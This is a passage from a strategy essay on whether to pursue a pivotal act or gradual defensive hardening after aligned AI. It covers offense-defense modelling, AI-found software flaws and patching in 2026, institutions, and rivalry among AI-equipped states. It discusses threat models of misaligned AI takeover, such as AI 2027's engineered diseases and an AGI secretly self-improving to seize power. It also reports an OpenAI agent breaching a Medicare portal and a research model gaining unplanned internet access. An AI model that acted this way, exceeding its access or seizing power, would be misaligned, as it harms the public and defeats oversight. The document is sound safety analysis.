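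Bostrom wants inventors to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. But he argues that this cannot solve the problem alone if destruction still has the advantage once technology is fully mature. He suggests that where mass destruction is easy, halving the number of people who want it might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a sufficiently powerful weapon needs only one user. A general solution would therefore require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance among them. As an example of such policing, he describes a camera and microphone that everybody has to wear around the neck, at perhaps $140 per person per year.

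If a later AI could be such a black ball, this is the best general argument for decisive prevention, including a pivotal act. However, Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks being confident that it is false would be unreasonable. His definition of devastation also covers much more than a permanent AI takeover, since it includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

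The economist Robin Hanson replied in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage by any of the usual means, such as bombs, germs or hacking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable, but it is weaker against the hypothesis itself, because a black ball could arrive without a prior trend.

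### Buterin's case for defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a program for building defenses in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants to develop technologies in biology, computer security, physical defense and information that protect people without giving more power to a central authority.

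Critics replied that there might not be time for this if powerful AI was only a few years away. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling argument against his essay and proposed two ways to gain time. The first was legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe. This would give everyone a reason to secure their machines. If that was not enough, he favored the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep working. He considered both measures temporary, since something that requires a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. Because this version of his program includes a worldwide off switch, it is closer to MIRI's position than the word "decentralized" suggests.

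In the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI eventually kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He prefers to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") rather than hunt down every potential attacker, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it for attack.

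His argument depends on nobody getting too far ahead. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but thought it would probably lose if it was six months behind. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed tolerable, because new infrastructure takes years to build and this slows an AI takeover too. Both could be right about different attacks, since a six-month delay matters much more if the attack is software than if the attacker has to build an army of robots.

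Kokotajlo also pointed out that armor is not always practical. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because nobody can make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful systems at any time are aligned.

### One weak domain

An attacker can choose where to attack. Suppose there are four domains (computers, biology, physical weapons and persuasion) and the defenses in each hold with probability 0.9. If the outcomes are independent and the attacker needs to win in only one domain, the probability that all the defenses hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To get a 90% chance overall, the defenses in each domain would have to hold with probability 97.4%.

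There may also be domains that nobody has listed. Abram Demski, who took part in the discussion of Buterin's response, expected a superintelligent AI to find a better method than any specific plan people can think of. Adding a fifth domain where defense holds with probability 0.9 would lower the chance that it holds in every domain to 59%.

The domains can also depend on one another. Buterin says his biological defenses work only if the hostile AI does not control local security forces, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and has not persuaded people that they need no protection. If the biological defenses and these three conditions each hold with probability 0.9, the chance of a successful defense in biology alone is again 66%.

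In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin said that defenders can survive weakness in one domain because strength in others compensates for it. Cannons defeated castles, for example, but he did not think this clearly made attack easier in war as a whole. The argument works if an attacker has to win in several domains, as when an army that destroys a castle still has to hold the land around it. But if one attack is enough, such as a disease that kills everybody, excellent computer security doesn't compensate for it.

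The weakest-domain argument therefore depends on how many domains the attacker has to win. Suppose a misaligned AI has to defeat people by force and also take over the power stations and factories that keep it running. If it needs to win in any two of the four domains instead of one, its chance of success falls from 34% to about 5%. Needing a second win protects the defenders less if their defenses tend to fail together. If all four fail only together, from a single cause such as a much more capable AI, the attacker's chance is 10% whether it needs one domain or two.

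Layers within a domain help for the same reason. If two independent layers each stop 84% of attacks, together they stop 97.4%, the level each domain needs for 90% safety overall. A second layer adds much less if both layers run the same software.

### Computer security

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking skills. Instead, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, it set up Project Glasswing to give a few major technology companies access so that they could secure their own software. In the model with 100 flaws, this means the defenders search first. If they have found 50 flaws when an attacker has found only 10, the attacker can use five of them, compared with 25 if both had found 50.

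AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks that require many steps. Some skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw separately from developing an exploit, which means working out how to use a known flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't.

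The gain in exploitation was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had considered the two models equal because they had looked at an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

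The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. The security company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library that AI tools had already examined, tried Mythos Preview, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main improvements were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter.

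A large gain in exploitation with a smaller gain in discovery may help attackers more than defenders, because a defender can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. But working exploits also help defenders by proving that a flaw is real and saving them from checking false alarms. The index can't show which side gained more, since only one of its benchmarks explicitly measures defense. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

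The curl case offers some support for the later part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. After enough searching, a stronger model found few new flaws, though a still stronger one might find flaws that all of these tools missed. Most software has been searched much less, so it is probably still at the stage where cheap AI helps attackers.

Buterin expects defense to win in the long run, because developers will use AI to find all the flaws in important code before they release it. He relies partly on a decline in flaws per thousand lines of code, but those figures come from an AI-generated survey and deserve little weight by themselves. His stronger argument is that a superintelligence powerful enough to take over the world should also be able to write a secure program. That would protect new software, but attackers could still exploit old code and hardware until somebody replaced it.

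### Biology

The weakest-domain argument is most worrying in biology, because a disease can copy itself and people cannot install a patch overnight. Buterin thinks several simple defenses would still be powerful together. He supposes that cleaner indoor air reduces transmission fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger general immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. Even measles would stop spreading, since a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.

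This estimate assumes that the defenses are almost everywhere. If only half of transmission happens in places with cleaner air, the cleaner air reduces total transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of four, and all the defenses together reduce it about sevenfold. Someone with measles could then still infect about two others. An attacker can also design a disease to get past these defenses, which measles did not evolve to do. Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but claims that it would be unlikely to kill everyone.

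Much of the evidence on attack concerns how much AI helps untrained people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This suggests that a lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025, even for people with AI help.

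AI may still add to the danger, because a trial of this size can miss a substantial effect. For example, if half of the participants had AI help and that help raised the success rate from 30% to 45%, the trial would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase. The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026. And a misaligned AI would not have to rely on novices, since it might be able to hire or deceive experts, or direct laboratory robots itself.

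Developers' judgments have become more cautious. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower risk threshold, which concerns existing types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The higher threshold matters more to this dispute because defenses prepared for known diseases may not work against a new one.

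### Physical weapons and persuasion

More spending on both sides may keep helping attackers in missile warfare. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80% of the interceptors hit, two missiles get through in an attack of 10, and 20 get through in an attack of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that such drones will eventually give defenders the advantage. A hostile AI would also need factories to make missiles or drones in large numbers, which would give others more time to notice it than a computer attack would.

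To defend against persuasion, Buterin proposes that people use AI systems loyal to them to warn them about manipulation. The assistant need not be as clever as the manipulator if recognizing a trick is easier than inventing one. He adds that protecting politicians, officials and key company staff might be enough at first, which is much easier than protecting everybody. Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. His question shows that defenses do not appear automatically, but not whether they would work once built.

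### Why past wars are a poor guide

Most evidence about attack and defense comes from conflicts between people, and human attackers need a world they can live in afterwards. A conqueror usually wants land, workers and working farms. A government that releases a plague endangers its own citizens, and one that starts a nuclear war has to expect retaliation. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, more because of fear and restraint than because of any ability to stop the missiles.

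A misaligned AI would have less reason for restraint. At first it would depend on people to run its power plants and make its chips, as Byrnes accepted. If robots took over that work, the AI could use weapons that make the world uninhabitable for people. Progress in robotics might therefore raise v even as defenses improved.

Some results from the theory of war do not carry over either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because deterring attacks is then expensive and wars are large. When attackers have a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. That is somewhat reassuring for a state that can recover from losing a war, but humanity's loss would be permanent.

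Deterrence might still restrain some AI systems. Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position would hesitate to attack if it had a high chance of at least partial failure, though that risk would not deter a system that its developer is about to replace.

### How the answers move v₀ and H

The evidence on software suggests that v might rise before it falls, which the model's formula does not allow. Biology raises the possibility that one domain improves slowly or never becomes safe. The table shows how much these possibilities matter when the other values stay as in the base case.

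| Assumption | v₀ | How v changes | Chance that no later system ever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four domains hold with probability 0.9 each, and the attacker needs one | 0.34 | H = 2 | 81% |
| The same, but the attacker needs two | 0.05 | H = 2 | 97% |
| AI helps attackers first | 0.8 | Stays there for two years, then H = 2 | 33% |
| Defenses improve slowly | 0.5 | H = 10 | 15% |
| One domain always leaves some danger | 0.5 | H = 2, but v never falls below 0.05 | 10% over a century, then toward zero |

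The third row provides the best argument for giving defenders early access to new models, since most of the added danger comes in the years before defenders catch up. The last row is closest to Bostrom's hypothesis, because the remaining danger keeps accumulating.

Even then, the world may not need a pivotal act against all later AI. Bostrom notes that targeted measures can partly protect against particular dangers, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone else. If controls like these cut the permanent danger in the weak domain from 0.05 to 0.005, the chance of getting through a century rises from 10% to about 60%.

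## Whether institutions would use aligned AI to strengthen defenses

Controls on synthetic DNA protect nobody until governments require them and companies apply them. The same goes for clean indoor air, secure software and most other defenses that aligned AI could help build. The hardening time, H, therefore depends both on how much protection aligned AI could provide if everyone used it well and on how much of that protection governments and firms would let it provide.

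Suppose AI could secure 95% of the computers it is allowed to work on, but the owners of only 60% of the world's important computers allow it. About 57% of the important computers would end up secure. A perfect AI could raise that only to 60%, and a hostile AI looking for computers to steal would target the unsecured ones.

### Why obvious improvements go unmade

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about institutions because of what he calls civilizational inadequacy. He argues that a society can fail for years to make a cheap and obvious improvement because nobody who could make it would gain by doing so. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he adds that such failures can also persist because decision-makers can't tell which expert is right, or because a system is broken in several places at once and nobody can improve it alone.

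For example, an estimated 70% of websites depend on the programming language PHP, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the project has only one full-time employee. Every owner of such a website benefits when somebody repairs PHP, but an owner who paid for the repairs would get only a tiny share of the benefit. AI reduces this problem by making repairs cheaper, since at some price a single large company will pay for everybody, but it doesn't change who has a reason to pay.

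### What COVID showed

The pessimists' main example is pandemic policy. Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, and every government had a strong interest in stopping one, yet many responded late or badly. Christiano admits in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that he lost confidence in institutions after COVID, which is a problem for his strategy because it relies on a great many of them.

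Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and American regulators authorized it in December. Testing, manufacturing and approval took most of the eleven months in between, and people still had to get the injections after that. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days.

Eleven months was also far less time than any earlier vaccine had taken, partly because governments paid in advance for doses that might have turned out to be useless. Institutions can move quickly when someone else will cover their losses if they fail. They also protect themselves better when they would suffer from their own neglect. A bank with poor security loses its own money, while a government that neglects pandemic preparation may lose nothing until its leaders have left office. Yudkowsky's theory therefore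 predicts that defenses will improve faster in banking than in public health, which is a serious problem if biology is the weakest domain.

Critch answers the pessimists by arguing that demonstrations can win over neutral outsiders. A case involving PHP is a small test of this. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody knew how to exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to help develop working attacks that threatened more than two thirds of the web. PHP's maintainers released a fix in October, and the feared wave of mass hacking mostly did not happen.

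The demonstration succeeded where the original bug reports had failed, but it only had to persuade a small organization to repair its own code. Persuading a legislature to restrict an industry is much harder, and nobody can safely demonstrate an AI takeover the way Calif demonstrated an attack on a website.

### Whether the same pessimism counts against a pivotal act

A pivotal act also depends on an institution, the AI's developer. Even with an aligned AI, the developer must keep its plan from leaking, choose an act that is sufficient, carry it out without a serious error, and withstand whatever governments do in response. If it has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of these, it has a 41% chance of succeeding at all four. The overall chance is 6% if each chance is 50%, and 81% if each is 95%. The case for the act therefore depends on the developer being far more competent than the institutions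 that the act's proponents don't trust to strengthen defenses.

A decisive act has the advantage of needing only one exceptional organization for a few months, while strengthening defenses needs thousands of ordinary ones for years. But one serious failure can ruin the act, whereas the effort to strengthen defenses can survive many separate failures.

A company usually gains little from reporting its own failure early, and leading AI developers have not shown that they will do so anyway. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Whatever caused the delay, victims who hear about a breach three months late cannot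 limit the damage in the meantime.

Yudkowsky's theory of inadequacy also supports Christiano's expectation that governments would respond forcefully to any attempted takeover, which makes them look more dangerous to anyone planning a pivotal act. Officials may neglect pandemic preparation because they gain nothing from it, but they have a strong incentive to defend their own state's power.

### The stages of hardening

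Most defensive work goes through four stages:

1. Find a weakness.
2. Make a fix.
3. Install the fix everywhere it is needed.
4. Confirm that it works and that no important site still lacks it.

Suppose the first two stages together take 60 days and installation takes 90, for a total of 150 days, leaving out confirmation. If AI cuts the first two stages to 2 days, they go 30 times faster, but the total falls only to 92 days. Even if AI made those stages instant, the total would still be 90 days. Halving the installation time without AI would save 45 days, compared with the 58 that AI saves. Doing both would bring the total down to 47 days.

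Sites can also be exposed to attack for longer even when the whole process gets shorter. Attackers often learn about a flaw from the fix, by comparing the old and new versions of a program. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that attackers now use AI for this. Suppose the slowest site installs a fix 90 days after its release. If an attacker needs 30 days to turn the fix into an attack, the site is exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day, the site is exposed for 89 days, even though the whole process has become 58 days shorter.

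### Which stages sped up in 2026

AI has greatly sped up the first stage. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

| Stage reached by November 2, 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

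Fewer than 2% of the candidates had completed the second stage, and Anthropic notes that a released fix may not be widely installed. The main limit is human review. Outside security companies had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed that 94% were real.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's September summary listed 421 fixes while its detailed ledger showed only 202. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws critical or high in severity, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, and some of it is ordinary delay. But it is growing quickly. Between September and November, Anthropic's models found about 57 new candidates for each additional fix.

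How quickly flaws get fixed seems to depend a great deal on who owns the code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and that some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Businesses using a weaker, publicly available model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the businesses repairing their own code. This fits Yudkowsky's account of incentives, but it also shows that firms will use AI for defense when they benefit.

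AI is less reliable at fixing security flaws than at finding them. In August, TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* described a test of AI-written fixes for six known flaws. Many of the fixes failed, changed how the software behaved or introduced new flaws. The test was small, but results like these mean that people have to spend longer checking AI-written fixes.

### Installation

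Organizations were installing fixes more slowly even before the surge in AI findings. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarizes data from 13,000 organizations on flaws that attackers were already known to be using. The organizations completely fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* adds, from the same Verizon report, that the median organization faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. If both figures describe the same flaws, organizations fixed about as many as before (39 out of 150, compared with 38 out of 100) but left more unfixed.

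Countries installed the PHP fix at very different rates. Six days after the fix came out, the security company Bitsight had rescanned 9.47 million servers that it had previously seen running vulnerable versions. EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S* (2026) reports that 26.2% of the American servers and 3.8% of the Chinese ones had the fix. If the same share of the remaining servers got it each week, 95% of the American servers would have it after about ten weeks, and 95% of the Chinese ones after about a year and a half. Both estimates are probably too optimistic, because the most diligent owners install first.

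Installing fixes quickly has its own risks. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, JPMorgan Chase's payments, Apple's App Store and an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA). A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's systems had failed to come back up as expected after repairs prompted by the PHP flaws. The NSA referred to routine maintenance.

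Blaming AI for the whole cluster of outages would be a mistake. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix from the summer and said AI was not the cause, and officials saw no evidence that the outages were linked. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also pointed to hurried repairs of flaws found by AI, but a named official gave that explanation only for the NSA's outage.

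The NSA installed a fix within a month, but its outage also shows why other institutions hesitate. A manager is blamed the same day if a repair shuts down a bank, but usually faces no consequences for putting the repair off. Clayton expects more outages as companies and agencies modernize old systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). If each outage makes managers more cautious, they could install fixes more slowly just as AI finds more fixes to install.

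### What companies and lawmakers have done

OpenAI provided the clearest example of a company slowing its own work for safety. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it described stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed with no live internet access for frontier training and with a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If AI capability doubles every four months, an 11-day pause leaves a developer about 6% less capable, relative to its rivals, than it would otherwise have been. That is a modest loss, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume.

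According to IFP, several industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have publicly suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development. But IFP considers policymakers poorly equipped to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing center, at least $84 million a year. Institutions can also fail by acting badly. IFP worries that a frightened public will demand hasty measures, such as a ban on new data centers, which would deprive defenders of computing power too.

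Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

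In the base case, 53% of the danger from later developers comes in the first 18 months after the lead runs out. A law that Congress passed only when that danger became obvious would miss more than half of it, but the same law could be ready in time if Congress passed it well before anyone built the first very powerful aligned system.

### What restraint can add

Slow institutions do less harm if dangerous systems arrive later. In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses "capability restraint", limiting or steering AI development so that safety work can keep up. A single company can restrain itself, as OpenAI briefly did, but gains only as much time as its lead allows. A national regulator can restrain every company in a country, and Carlsmith has more hope for this than for restraint between countries. Rival states would have to let somebody inspect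 their most secret AI methods before a new system is approved, and they may not trust any inspector to keep those secrets.

Even so, rivals do not always have a reason to race. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the other country is racing, you may as well race too. If it is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which is justified only if winning is worth a great deal. Each side's best choice can be to do what the other does, so a race can start simply because the countries expect one. This reasoning fails if either government doesn't believe in the danger.

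Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled AI chips could prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years. He is much less confident about decades, because algorithms keep improving. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an outlaw developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. A halt might slow algorithmic progress, and automated research might speed it up.

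Restraint also has drawbacks. Enforcing it could give one government or coalition a frightening amount of power, and democracies that held back could lose ground to authoritarian states. Waiting also prolongs other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and safe superintelligence would eliminate them, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith expects each of the first few years of delay to lower it by much more than that.

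The benefit of restraint depends on what institutions do with the time. In the model, a two-year halt on new attempts, starting when the lead runs out, raises the chance that no later misaligned system ever wins. That chance rises from 73% to 89% if H is two years, but only from 15% to 21% if H is ten years.

### How the answers move H

Hardening the world takes many rounds of repairs, so H is much longer than the 150 days in the example. The second and third rows of the table assume that H shrinks in the same proportion as the 150-day total. All other values match the base case unless the row gives a change.

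| What institutions do | H, in years | Chance that no later system ever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2 | 73% |
| Use AI to find and fix flaws, but install no faster | 1.2 | 85% |
| Also install twice as fast | 0.6 | 95% |
| Fall behind as the work piles up | 5 | 40% |
| Fall behind, but halt new attempts for two years | 5 | 55% |
| Start hardening 18 months late | 2 | 55% |

The evidence from 2026 best fits the second row for companies that repair their own code and the fourth row for software that depends on volunteers. Governments that wait for a crisis before legislating are closer to the last row.

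If a and b are equal, a pivotal act needs more than a 95% chance of working to be the better choice in the third row, but only a little over 40% in the fourth. Someone who chooses the fourth row because institutions are incompetent should also doubt the developer's competence. If the developer has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of its four tasks, the act has a 41% chance of working, which makes the two strategies about equally good.

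## Whether many aligned AIs serving rivals stay at peace

Even if every later developer succeeded at alignment, the world would contain several very powerful AIs whose principals distrust one another. The model's cumulative hazard, X, does not include war between them. If the chance of such a war causing an irreversible catastrophe were 2% a year for ten years, the chance of a good outcome in the base case would fall from 73% to about 60%.

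### Why alignment does not bring peace

An aligned AI takes on the conflicts of whoever it serves. If two governments claim the same island, each government's AI will help it get the island, and better alignment only makes the AI more dependable in that fight.

A state's success at alignment can give its rivals a reason to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two reasons for a state to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Alignment removes only the first danger. Rivalry also makes alignment less likely, because officials who fear falling behind may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their own AI.

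### Herd's argument and the replies

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, set out a pessimistic view of a world with many aligned AIs in 2024, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* The argument has five steps:

1. The people in charge of the first AGIs will make them follow orders instead of serving humanity as a whole. Obedience is easier to achieve, and people who run AI projects tend to like power.
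2. If takeoff is fairly slow, a pivotal act will be risky or bloody, so the first developers may not attempt one.
3. AGIs therefore spread to more and more owners, and eventually become able to improve themselves without human help.
4. Somebody orders an AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, make itself more intelligent, and take over.
5. Whoever does this first probably wins, and the owners with the fewest scruples are likely to go first.

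The risk that some owner gives that order rises sharply with the number of owners. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of giving it. The chance that nobody gives it in ten years is then about 61% with five owners and less than 1% with fifty.

One commenter replied that defenders can grow exponentially too, and that they start with far more resources. Herd answered that responsible owners would be reluctant to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, into a weapons factory, so they would start late. Herd also thought physics favors attackers, since releasing a lot of energy is much easier than building something that can withstand it.

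Another commenter expected everyone who wants to survive to unite against an aggressor, and thought that more AGI owners would make this coalition larger and preparations for an attack harder to hide. Herd accepted that more participants might strengthen nuclear deterrence, but argued that an AGI that can supply all its own needs makes allies unnecessary, and that its owner might expect to survive the war.

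Aligned AIs could also warn their owners against a race to attack. If such a race would probably ruin everyone, and the typical participant would do better by cooperating, a superhuman adviser should notice. Herd agreed but was not sure that a workable form of cooperation exists.

The most damaging objection is that an early AGI would struggle to improve itself in secret, because it would need either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to hide, or extremely precise manufacturing of its own. Herd conceded that this delays the danger until robots are about as capable as human workers, which Herd expected within ten years. Even then, the project has to stay hidden. A two-year project has an 8% chance of remaining secret if others have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, and a 62% chance if the monthly risk is 2%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well the owners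 can watch one another.

The replies did not persuade Herd, who concluded that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spreads. In the hopeful version, a government declares a worldwide moratorium, enforces it with its AGI, using as little force as possible, and shares the benefits. But this act would carry the same risk of escalation that made Herd doubt, in the second step, that anyone would try it.

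### Four conditions for stability

Rivals with powerful AI are most likely to stay at peace under four conditions:

1. They are roughly equal in power. Otherwise the strongest can expect to win a war, and a weaker one may attack before the gap grows.
2. Each can survive a first strike and hit back. Equality does not guarantee this, since two equally good duelists are both in danger from whoever shoots first.
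3. Each can check what the others are doing. Without checks, a secret weapons program may go unnoticed, and rivals may mistake a harmless project for one.
4. Each can make promises that the others have good reason to believe.

The table shows why surviving a first strike matters so much. The invented numbers measure how good each outcome is for one side, where 0 means destruction. The rival has the same options and payoffs.

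| Situation | Own choice | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can survive a first strike | Wait | 80 | 20 |
| Both can survive a first strike | Strike | 20 | 10 |
| Neither can survive a first strike | Wait | 80 | 0 |
| Neither can survive a first strike | Strike | 90 | 30 |

If both sides can survive an attack, each does better to wait whatever its rival does, because attacking brings retaliation. If neither can, each does better to strike whatever its rival does, so both strike and get 30 each instead of the 80 each they could have had if both had waited.

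A principal with no wish to rule the world can face the same pressure. Suppose victory is worth only 60, less than peace. If neither side can survive a first strike, striking is still better when the rival is more than 40% likely to strike. Inspections can prevent such a war by showing each side that the other is not preparing to attack.

Promises are harder to arrange. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational states sometimes fight even when a bargain would leave both better off. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that both problems are especially likely between people and AI, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Two governments comparing their AI systems would have the same trouble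 measuring them.

AI might help rivals make credible promises to each other. In the scenario *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AIs design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty, whatever orders anyone gives it later. Such an AI would make a promise credible only if each side could confirm that the other had not hidden an exception in the design.

### When one power comes to dominate

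The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future the "polarity problem". Their basic model is about AIs that seek power for themselves, but its timing applies equally to AIs that serve rival states. The leader comes to dominate if

**attack time < lag + defense time**

The leader can strike as soon as it has prepared an attack. The follower doesn't have its AI until the lag has passed, and it then needs time to prepare a defense. How long takeoff lasts makes no difference in this model, because both sides go through it.

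In the base case, the leader is six months ahead, so it dominates if it can prepare a decisive attack in less than six months, even if the follower could build its defenses instantly. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lead is about 60, the attack time 6 and the defense time 3 (in days, say), and dominance is practically certain. If the lead is 15 and the attack time 30, the probability of dominance falls to 0.3%.

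The model favors the leader too much if defenders can begin before they have an equally advanced AI. Suppose the lag is six months, an attack takes four months and a defense takes three. If the follower waits until it catches up, its defense is ready in month nine, five months after the attack. But if it starts at once with weaker AI, its defense could be ready in month three, a month before the attack. Giving defenders this head start is much of the purpose of gradual strengthening, and it is also why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favor automated repair of software flaws.

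A leader that could dominate may still not try, because the attack might fail. With the payoffs from the table, victory is worth 90, peace 80 and a failed attack 20, so attacking is worthwhile only if it has more than an 86% chance of success. If a failed attack instead left the leader with 78, almost as much as peace, a 17% chance would be enough. Credible retaliation can therefore protect a follower even if its defenses are imperfect.

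Uncertainty about who is ahead can also discourage attacks, since an AI that might be behind has more reason to defend itself. Having more rivals can discourage attacks too. An attacker with an independent 90% chance of defeating each opponent has an 81% chance of defeating two opponents, but only a 39% chance of defeating all nine if there are nine.

This is a problem for inspections, which might show the leader that it can win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that information prevents wars mainly when the parties can make a bargain and keep it, and their model assumes that the parties cannot. Openness is therefore safest between rivals who are roughly equal or can already make credible promises.

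### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that rival states already restrain one another. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with espionage and covert interference with training, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and finally to missiles. Each state expects this response and is therefore deterred from making such a bid.

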